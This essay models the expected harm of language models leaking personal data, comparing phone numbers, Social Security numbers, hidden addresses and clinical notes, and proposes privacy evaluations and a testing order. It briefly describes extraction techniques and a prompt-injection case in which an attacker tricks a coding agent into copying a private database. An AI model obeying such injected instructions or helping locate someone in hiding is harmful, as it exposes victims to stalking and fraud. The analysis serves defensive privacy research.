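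Assume for now that the model gives each of these to 1% of the people who ask for it (e = 0.01). *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, so 1% is a moderate value. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that verbatim memorization doesn't necessarily predict what ordinary questions can extract, so the 1% figure is still an assumption.

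The model increases each seeker's chance of success by e(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance of getting the information without the model. Here e is 0.01. If 98% of seekers could get the plumber's number anyway, the increase is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If only 1% could learn the patient's diagnosis anyway, the increase is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about fifty times as much. The table also includes the other inputs.

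| | Phone number | Social Security number | Hidden address | Clinical note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers (N) | 100, assumed | 1, by construction | 1, assumed | 2, assumed |
| Success without the model (p₀) | 98%, assumed | 90%, assumed | 30%, assumed | 1%, assumed |
| Extraction rate (e) | 1%, assumed | 1%, assumed | 1%, assumed | 1%, assumed |
| Extra acquisitions | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.0198 |
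| Chance of misuse (m) | 1%, assumed | 1%, from breach studies | 0.1%, assumed | 10%, assumed |
| Loss (L) | $20, assumed | $3,430, from a victim survey | $14.2 million, official value of a death | $10,000, assumed |
| Marginal harm | $0.004 | $0.03 | $99 | $20 |

With these inputs, leaking a Social Security number is slightly more likely to lead to a fraud (10 in a million) than leaking a hidden address is to lead to a killing (7 in a million). But a killing does about 4,000 times as much harm as a fraud, so leaking one hidden address does as much expected harm as leaking roughly 2,900 Social Security numbers.

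#### The Social Security number

Most fraudsters don't care whose number they use, so it makes little sense to count the people looking for one office worker's number. Breach studies instead give a rough rate of 5 to 10 victims per thousand records. That rate already covers every thief who got hold of a record, so N is 1 and m is 1%, the upper end of the range. This is high for a model leak, which gives thieves scattered details instead of a tidy file. The loss is the average when a thief opens a new account, including money that banks refund.

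Social Security numbers appear in training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found 2,342 of them in a widely used collection of scanned documents. In an earlier sample of résumés from that collection, 7.7% included a Social Security number and 43.6% a date of birth. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found pictures of Social Security numbers, passports and credit cards in a dataset scraped from the web, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether a picture came from a breach or from its owner. Both collections consist of images, so a text model would learn the numbers only if a developer converted the images to text.

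#### The hidden address

Violent men can often find a former partner without a chatbot. An older report described by the National Institute of Justice lists postal, voter, vehicle and school records among the legitimate sources of victims' locations. NNEDV's *Why Privacy and Confidentiality Matters for Victims of Domestic & Sexual Violence* adds data broker sites, online court records and pictures that organizations post. Some states give survivors a placeholder address that state agencies must accept. However, CyberScoop's *People search websites create privacy nightmares for abortion rights advocates* reports that states rarely seal the underlying public records. Alexis Moore, a lawyer and survivor, told The American Prospect (2019) that she would have died if she had relied on such a program. None of these sources gives a rate, so the 30% remains a guess.

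The chance of a killing is also a guess. *Post-separation abuse*, a review of research, reports that intimate partners kill about 1,700 women a year in the United States and estimates that 44% of these women, or about 750, had separated from the killer. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would fit if 750,000 separated women a year had a violent former partner who knew where they lived, but the 750,000 is made up too.

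Some violence around a separation doesn't depend on knowing the woman's new address. *Partner violence surrounding divorce* found in Finnish records that women's risk of hospitalization for assault was particularly high 6 to 12 months before the divorce, when many of them were probably still living with their husbands. But a man who is hunting for a woman in hiding is probably more dangerous than the average violent ex-husband.

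#### The clinical note

The best evidence on extracting diagnoses comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 family-practice patients, then had it write notes about particular patients. They measured its success with the AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random patient with a diagnosis above a random patient without it, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

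When the prompt contained only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the average AUROC was 0.53. With the patient's name, birth date, doctor, practice and last visit date, the AUROC was 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. The researchers also tested similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With acquaintance-level facts, the model did equally well on both groups, so it was only guessing. With appointment details, it did much better on the patients whose notes it had trained on.

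The extraction rate for a diagnosis therefore depends on who is asking. It is close to zero for a stranger and possibly far above 1% for someone who has seen an appointment reminder. Some people with appointment details, such as billing staff, can probably see the diagnosis anyway, so they learn nothing new from the model. The two seekers in the table are people like an estranged husband who can still read the patient's email.

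When given appointment details, the model attributed HIV only to patients who had it. But about 46% of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with 0.9% of those in the training set. Suppose the model attributes HIV to 30% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Across the training set, nearly four out of five of these attributions would be false. The test included only about 109 patients without HIV, so a model with that 1% error rate would still have a one-in-three chance of making no false attributions in it.

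*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) counted 3,192 correct pieces of protected health information in 10,000 outputs of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The count includes details such as ages and place names, and the testers gave the model the beginnings of real notes, so it can't be used as an extraction rate for diagnoses.

### When more people start looking

Extraction adds 0.02 acquisitions of the plumber's number among 100 seekers. Now suppose that a chatbot makes searching so easy that 150 people look for it. The extra acquisitions are

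150 × 0.9802 − 100 × 0.98 ≈ 49

and the marginal harm rises from less than a cent to $9.81. Almost none of this depends on memorization. If the model had memorized nothing and merely attracted 50 more people to a search that works 98% of the time, the increase would still be 49.

Most of those 49 people are presumably looking for a plumber. If newcomers are a tenth as likely to misuse the number, the marginal harm falls to about $1, which is still thirty times the estimate for the Social Security number. This adjustment affects the estimate for the hidden address less, because few people besides the husband have any reason to look for it.

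### Repetition and availability

These calculations treat the model and the other sources as independent. That is doubtful for text from the open web, because a number that appears on fifty pages is easier both to extract from the model and to find elsewhere. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested whether models associated 200 people in Wikidata, a public database, with facts such as their occupation and birthplace. LLaMA 3.1-8B ranked the true answer above the false ones 38.8% of the time for the better-known half and 22.4% for the rest. The gap between well-known and ordinary people might be larger, since even the lesser-known half were prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry.

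Ignoring this link can greatly exaggerate the harm. Suppose that half of the people in a dataset are well documented, with p₀ at 99% and e at 27%, while the other half are obscure, with p₀ at 50% and e at 0.2%. (The two extraction rates are roughly those for the most and least repeated Enron email addresses, and the values of p₀ are assumptions.) Using the averages of e and p₀ gives an increase of 0.136 × 0.255, or 3.5 percentage points. Calculating the groups separately gives

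(0.27 × 0.01 + 0.002 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.00185

or about 0.19 points. The shortcut overstates the increase about nineteen times.

Takedowns, by contrast, increase the model's contribution. If the plumber retires and deletes his website, p₀ might fall from 98% to 20%. The model's contribution per seeker then rises fortyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.008, although the model hasn't changed. Under Europe's right to be forgotten, people can ask search engines to stop showing particular pages in searches for their names. Staufer cites research in which Google received an average of 47,000 such requests a month and approved between 48% and 97% of those in more sensitive categories, such as addresses and sexual orientation.

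Repetition in private records raises e but doesn't change p₀. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data different numbers of times. Given the text leading up to each one, Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of them when they had appeared once, 36% when they had appeared five times and 90% when they had appeared ten times. In a related test with ten copies, a small Llama model reproduced 64% and Gemma-3-1B almost none, so a clinic can't assume that its model has the same threshold as another.

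Doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next, which creates this kind of repetition. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the memorized passages that revealed something specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. But 36% of all memorized text was boilerplate, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. Counting this boilerplate as leaked diagnoses would overstate e.

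### Putting a value on fear and injury

The $14.2 million figure for a death comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated for 2025. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

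The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which people weigh safety. These are poor models for being hunted by a former husband, because a roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work has chosen the risk and isn't afraid of anyone. A woman whose former husband has found her may give up her job and move again even if he never touches her. The official value of a death doesn't include any of this harm.

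It also leaves out nonfatal injuries. The US government table *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars* uses vehicle crash costs to value injuries at five levels of severity, from 0.3% to 67% of the value of a death. The middle level is 8%, or about $1.15 million at the current value of a death. If 1% of men who got the address caused a middle-level injury, the estimate for the hidden address would rise from $99 to about $180. The 1% is another guess, and crash costs may not include much of the fear that follows an assault.

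For distress without physical injury, economists can ask people what they would pay to keep their data private. In *Unpacking privacy*, Skatova, McDonald and colleagues (2023) surveyed 262 people online. They asked them to imagine a smartphone app that was free if they shared their data for marketing and other purposes, but cost a monthly fee if they didn't. Those willing to pay to keep their medical records private would pay an estimated £25.10 a month when they accepted or rejected a series of prices, and £22.50 when they set a slider. For location data, the figures were £28.50 and £11.80. People's ranking of the kinds of data was more stable, with bank and medical records at the top.

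At £25.10 a month, ten years of payments come to about £3,000, or $4,000 at the exchange rate Skatova and colleagues used. The participants would pay this to prevent the sharing itself, whether or not anyone misused the data, so the formula should multiply it by acquisitions, with no reduction for m. That raises the estimate for the clinical note from $20 to about $80. Ten years is an arbitrary choice, though, and someone who would pay £25 a month to keep her records from a marketing company might pay far more to keep them from her husband.

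How much people would pay for privacy also depends on what they can afford. A woman who has fled her home may have very little money to offer, however much she needs privacy. Asking what compensation people would accept for giving up their data avoids that limit, but the answers still vary widely. Skatova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who thought their weight was unusual demanded more money to reveal it. Because of such differences, an average will understate the loss to the people with the most to hide.

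Identity theft estimates also leave out most of the distress victims suffer, but including it wouldn't change the estimate for a leaked Social Security number much. If a tenth of victims suffered severe distress valued at $10,000 each, the average loss would rise by $1,000 and the marginal harm would rise from 3.4 cents to 4.4 cents.

### Which guesses change the order

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

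| Change | Original estimate | New estimate | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number: 150 people look for it, not 100 | $0.004 | $9.81 | Third, up from fourth |
| Social Security number: p₀ is 50%, not 90% | $0.03 | $0.17 | Third, no change |
| Hidden address: p₀ is 90%, not 30% | $99 | $14 | Second, down from first |
| Hidden address: 1 man in 10,000 kills, not 1 in 1,000 | $99 | $10 | Second, down from first |
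| Clinical note: e is 20%, not 1% | $20 | $396 | First, up from second |
| Clinical note: e is zero | $20 | $0 | Fourth, down from second |

The extraction rate for the clinical note, e, matters most. The note ranks above the hidden address once e passes 5%, which seems plausible if the attacker has appointment details. It ranks last if the attacker is a stranger who knows only public facts. The clinic's training method can also change e. When Noor and colleagues trained their models with differential privacy at ε = 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. However, this training cut the small Llama model's accuracy on a test of logical inference from 79% to 47%, so a clinic might not want the safer model.

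Changing e or p₀ cannot raise the marginal harm of leaking the Social Security number above the original $99 for the address. Even if the model always gave the correct number and no criminal already had it, the marginal harm would be m × L, or $34.

The estimate for the hidden address is probably too high for memorization, since the address may be newer than the training text. If a search tool found the woman's address 30% of the time, about as often as Grok found ordinary people's addresses, the estimate would be nearly $3,000. The true figure should be well below that, because she is harder to find than most people and the tool would mostly rely on pages her husband could find himself.

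These figures are for a single leaked item, and some kinds of data leak in much larger numbers than others. A million Social Security numbers at 3.4 cents each add up to about $34,000 of extra harm, the same as roughly 350 hidden addresses.

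## What this means for privacy evaluations

If leaking one hidden address can do as much expected harm as leaking thousands of Social Security numbers, a developer shouldn't put equal effort into testing for each kind of leak. Neither researchers nor developers seem to set their priorities by expected harm. Academic papers concentrate on memorization and on hiding chats from the provider, while developers' published tests mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests and resists manipulation.

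### Where the research effort goes

Mireshghallah and Li divide privacy incidents into five kinds. They used GPT-4.1 to find 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and to sort them by the kind of incident each could help detect or prevent.

| Kind of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A model reproduces its training data | GPT-2 prints Peter's phone number | 48.4% |
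| Chats leak from the company that holds them | DeepSeek leaves a database open to the public, with chat histories among more than a million log lines | 43.6% |
| A model infers something private | ChatGPT works out where someone took a photo of a dimly lit bar | 5.8% |
| An agent passes on data it can reach | In a security demonstration, an attacker tricks a coding agent into copying a private database into a support ticket | 2.0% |
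| A model searches out scattered facts | ChatGPT finds the name of someone's cat in a web page's hidden code | 0.2% |

The first two kinds account for 92% of the papers, a share that Mireshghallah and Li consider badly out of line with the real threats. But that 92% covers more than memorization. The first category includes work on stealing whole models, and much of the second is about techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without collecting people's raw data in one place. Many of the papers also can't have been about chatbots, because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost seven years into the period.

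The 0.2% is also uncertain. Mireshghallah and Li checked 50 of GPT-4.1's classifications and found 96% correct. At that error rate, GPT-4.1 would have put about 53 papers in the wrong category, while 0.2% is only two or three papers. The choice of conferences matters too, since the three neglected kinds made up 4.4% of privacy papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language-processing conferences. The count leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers are more likely to study how people get hurt.

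Even an accurate count of papers wouldn't show that the research effort was misplaced. Researchers write many papers on some problems because those problems have clear definitions and scores, and some harms are better addressed by a product decision than by more research. xAI, for instance, didn't need a new paper to stop Grok from giving out home addresses.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, more usefully compare research with actual attacks. They discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, calculated changes that make a model misclassify them. One paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to cause harm in a working product. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

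By this standard, memorization looks overstudied. Mireshghallah and Li describe real breaches at AI companies, but for memorized training data they cite only experiments. The lack of recorded attacks is weak reassurance, because victims of a chatbot leak rarely find out and because it can go out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged in 2025 that models posed only a moderate risk as assistants to hackers. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

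### What developers test

OpenAI tests how its models respond to requests involving personal data. For ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and use software, OpenAI rated 98.8% of answers as not unsafe on one standard set of requests, 99.6% on another, and 93.2% on a harder set. OpenAI reports that its newer voice models scored 95% to 96% on a similar test, the same as the models they replaced. OpenAI built that test around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often the voice models mishandle ordinary requests.

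These scores measure compliance with OpenAI's policies. They don't show whether an address in a noncompliant answer was correct, whether the model had memorized it, or whether a people-search site would have sold it for a dollar. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows an EU template, mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" in the training data but gives no estimate of how much gets through.

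Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and has no section on memorization or privacy. The closest tests are conversations in which a simulated user gradually tries to get help with tracking and surveillance. Mythos 5.1 did worse on these than Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a decline in the same area from Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the later Mythos 5.2 under many of the same headings.

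Test conversations in which a user asks for help tracking someone are much closer to what a stalker might type than memorization tests are. But they measure how readily the model helps, not whether its help is useful. A model could fail such a test by giving a wrong address, even though that address wouldn't help a stalker find his victim.

Google has published more about memorization itself. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its researchers gave the models 50 tokens of training text and checked whether their next 50 tokens of output matched the original. They scanned the matches for personal data and found none. But a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so this test would miss a number that a model reproduced in the middle of new wording.

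The Chinese company Z.AI, which develops open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), recently set out its approach to risk with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control, but not for leaks of personal data. It does list privacy as a benefit of open models, because an organization can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive records elsewhere.

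*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve company safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. These frameworks, too, tend to cover preset categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

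Regulators rely on these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit theirs to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, but a leak that endangers one woman would hardly count as large-scale. A company could probably follow the code without ever testing whether its model gives out home addresses, although the GDPR would still apply.

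Mireshghallah and Li's complaint about academic research therefore doesn't apply to developers. Only 2% of the papers study agents passing on data they can access, but OpenAI and Anthropic both test extensively for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email hijack a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an automated test, up from 96.23%. Even that rate may not protect an agent that can read someone's mail. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

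### A test of what the model adds

An evaluation can go wrong by measuring something attackers don't need. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so writing the emails may never have been the hard part. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes may measure the wrong skill.

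Passage completion is a flawed privacy test, and few attackers could use it. A better evaluation would give people a realistic task and compare how they do with and without the model, as the framework by Kapoor and colleagues requires.

Researchers would recruit several hundred adults who agree to let strangers look for them. Each would complete an answer key with details such as their current address, phone number, birth date and pet's name. The sample should include people who have just moved and people who have had data brokers delete their records. These two groups would stand in for people in hiding, whom researchers should not ask to take part.

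Ordinary people would do the searching, with up to an hour and $20 for each target. The researchers would randomly assign the searchers to three groups, and each group would have different people looking for the same targets.

| Group | Tools | What its success rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Search engines and people-search sites | p₀ |
| Model alone | The model with web search switched off | e, the extraction rate |
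| Model and search | The model with web search, plus all the ordinary tools | p₁ |

The last group keeps the ordinary tools because a real seeker would still have them. Its score would be

score = Σ w(j) · Σ v(T) · [p₁(j, T) − p₀(j, T)]

summed over every item of data j and every time limit T. Here w(j) is a weight for how sensitive the item is, and v(T) is the share of real seekers who would give up after time T. The two probabilities are the shares of searchers who have the correct item by then, with and without the model. An address that everyone finds in time cancels out, so only correct data that the ordinary tools missed adds to the score.

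Time saved counts too. Suppose that 60% of seekers give up after ten minutes and 40% after an hour. With ordinary tools, 30% of searchers have the address at ten minutes and 70% at an hour. With the model, the figures are 65% and 75%. The gain is then

0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.23

or 23 percentage points. If every seeker were willing to spend the hour, it would be only 5.

Searchers would have to commit to one answer for each item. The researchers should report wrong answers separately, because these can endanger strangers.

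The developer could also compare the groups to learn what to fix. If the model finds almost nothing on its own but does well with search, as in the experiments that profiled computer scientists, the developer should change what the search tool returns. If the model on its own finds addresses that the ordinary tools missed, the problem is in the training data.

A large developer could afford the test, but detecting small effects would be expensive. About 30 searches per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 65%, but detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250. At $25 an hour, those searches would cost roughly $31,000 per group, before any broker fees.

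Volunteers also aren't typical of people with something to hide, and the weights are value judgments. The test estimates p but not N, m or L, so it doesn't show how many casual seekers an easy tool would attract or how many of them would do harm.

For private records such as clinical notes and chats, the comparison with data brokers is mostly unnecessary because brokers don't sell them. The difficulty is telling whether a model remembers a record or is guessing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a closed-book test, in which they remove the description of a patient's case and ask for the diagnosis from the patient's identifier alone. They also ask with the description included, to check that the model has learned its task. Testing the same model before it is trained on the records gives an estimate of how often it would be right by luck.

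Invented data can also help. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of what commercial AI agents retain in memory, used made-up users with fake health information and Social Security numbers. Public collections of real chats usually have such details removed, and an auditor needs to know exactly where each detail came from.

### The case for testing memorization

Mireshghallah and Li call the memorization of pre-training data "overrated", and they object mainly to tests on text scraped from the public web. But they consider leaks of private fine-tuning data a real danger, and they cite research in which fine-tuning raised memorization rates from 0–5% to 60–75%.

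The distinction is harder to maintain when a developer mixes private material into general training. OpenAI reports that it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, and that it also obtained private datasets from other companies. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic also lists data from Claude users who have "opted in". Some users may not realize what they have agreed to. Mireshghallah and Li point out that clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT can let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out.

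For open-weight models, the only good time to run the test is before release, because the developer can't recall the parameters afterward. Methods for making a trained model forget something are fragile. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the best of them. They consider filtering the data before training one of the most durable defenses, since nobody can recover what the model never learned.

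Training data can also outlast the pages it came from. OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about March 2013, so it could include pages that their owners took down years ago and that search tools no longer find.

Memorization tests are also easy to run. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from training text and gave several models the words before each one. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. The researchers recommend aggressive filtering of training data. The 13.6% is a poor measure of harm because the test did not control for hints in the prompt, and Luo and colleagues found that hints explained most of the successes in their own tests.

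A test like this is better suited to catching a broken filter. Suppose a collection contains 100 million phone numbers and the filter removes 99% of them, leaving a million. If most of the remaining numbers are in a format the filter doesn't recognize, a few thousand prompts might expose the mistake. Such mistakes are plausible, given what the raw data contains. Mireshghallah and Li report that researchers found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that 63% of them appeared on more than one page. OpenAI lists Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't say which editions it used.

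Mireshghallah and Li argue that text appearing fewer than four times in pre-training data poses no significant risk. The Enron results roughly fit this, since models recovered only 0.2% to 0.3% of email addresses that appeared up to three times. But Mireshghallah and Li cite the GPT-2 extraction study, which treats memorization of rare text as the more serious privacy problem. A 0.3% recovery rate is also not negligible for text as sensitive as someone's psychiatric history.

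A better argument against giving memorization priority is that removing an address from the training data does little good if the model can look it up. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this limit for dangerous knowledge in general, because filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that a search tool supplies. A stalker using a chatbot with web access is less likely to need memorized data than search results, so a developer that reports a low memorization rate for that chatbot has tested the less likely source of a leak.

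### What private training costs

Differential privacy limits memorization during training, but it also reduces model performance, and that loss can be weighed against the value of preventing leaks. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2. Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with 50 tokens of training text. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

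VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to a single stretch of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If a phone number appears in one stretch, training on that stretch can make any outcome at most about 7 times as likely, ignoring a tiny extra term. If the number appears in six stretches, the limit rises to exp(12), or about 160,000 times, which is practically no protection. VaultGemma's training therefore best protects details that appear only once, which ordinary models seldom reproduce anyway.

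A developer of a general chatbot would have little reason to accept this trade for public web text. By the earlier estimates, a million leaked Social Security numbers would do about $34,000 of extra harm, far less than five years of progress is worth. Filtering the data and removing duplicates make more sense. Anthropic reports doing both to the training data for Fable 5.1, but doesn't report how well they work on personal data.

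Private records justify a higher price. The family practice whose notes Ronaghi and colleagues used had 26,948 patients, of whom about 0.9%, or 243 people, had HIV. At $20 each, the estimated harm from memorizing those diagnoses would be about $4,900. If the extraction rate were 20% instead of 1%, the estimate would be about $96,000, and other sensitive diagnoses would add to both figures. A loss of accuracy as large as the one Noor and colleagues measured after private fine-tuning could easily cost a clinic more than $4,900 in bad drafts and wasted time.

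Less demanding measures may give much of the same protection. The model in Ronaghi's study revealed diagnoses mainly to someone who could supply the patient's name and appointment details, so removing those from the notes before training would probably help a great deal. Mireshghallah and Li also cite Google research suggesting that companies could apply differential privacy to each user's whole contribution when fine-tuning, though this would take considerably more computing.

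### An order for testing

The table ranks sources of personal data by how much harm a leak about one person might add, given who can use the model.

| Rank | Data and access | Reason for the rank | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private records used in fine-tuning, with outsiders able to query the model | Almost nobody could get the data otherwise, and repetition is common | Closed-book questions, compared with the model before fine-tuning |
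| 2 | Private mail or files that an agent can open | The data is just as scarce, but an attacker has to trick the agent | Prompt injection with planted personal data |
| 3 | The public web, through a search tool open to everyone | The tool can find recent addresses and join scattered facts | The three-group comparison |
| 4 | Users' chats in the training data of a public chatbot | The data is scarce, but most details appear only once or twice | Extraction of planted details |
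| 5 | Web text in a model anyone can download | Most of the data is available elsewhere, but the release is permanent | Passage completion before release |
| 6 | Web text in a model the developer hosts | Most of the data is available elsewhere, and the developer can filter answers | The same quick test, as a check on data filtering |

This order isn't adjusted for the number of users. A clinic's model may have fifty users, while a public chatbot may have hundreds of millions, so the third row could easily account for the most total harm. A company that runs a public chatbot and has no clinical records should start with that row.

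Researchers who study memorization might also object to the fifth row, because a developer can change a search tool within days of finding a problem but can never fix a copy of a model on someone else's computer. That is a good reason to run the test before release. The test still doesn't need a larger budget than the comparison with search tools, because a few thousand prompts cost very little.

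Critics who argue from rights would add that a developer has legal duties even to the plumber, whose phone number belongs at the bottom of the table.

A developer can't give special protection to the address of a woman in hiding without knowing that she is hiding, because her address looks like any other in training text or search results. A list of people in hiding would itself be extremely dangerous to leak. The alternative is to give the same protection to every private person's home address, which would also inconvenience people with harmless reasons for asking.
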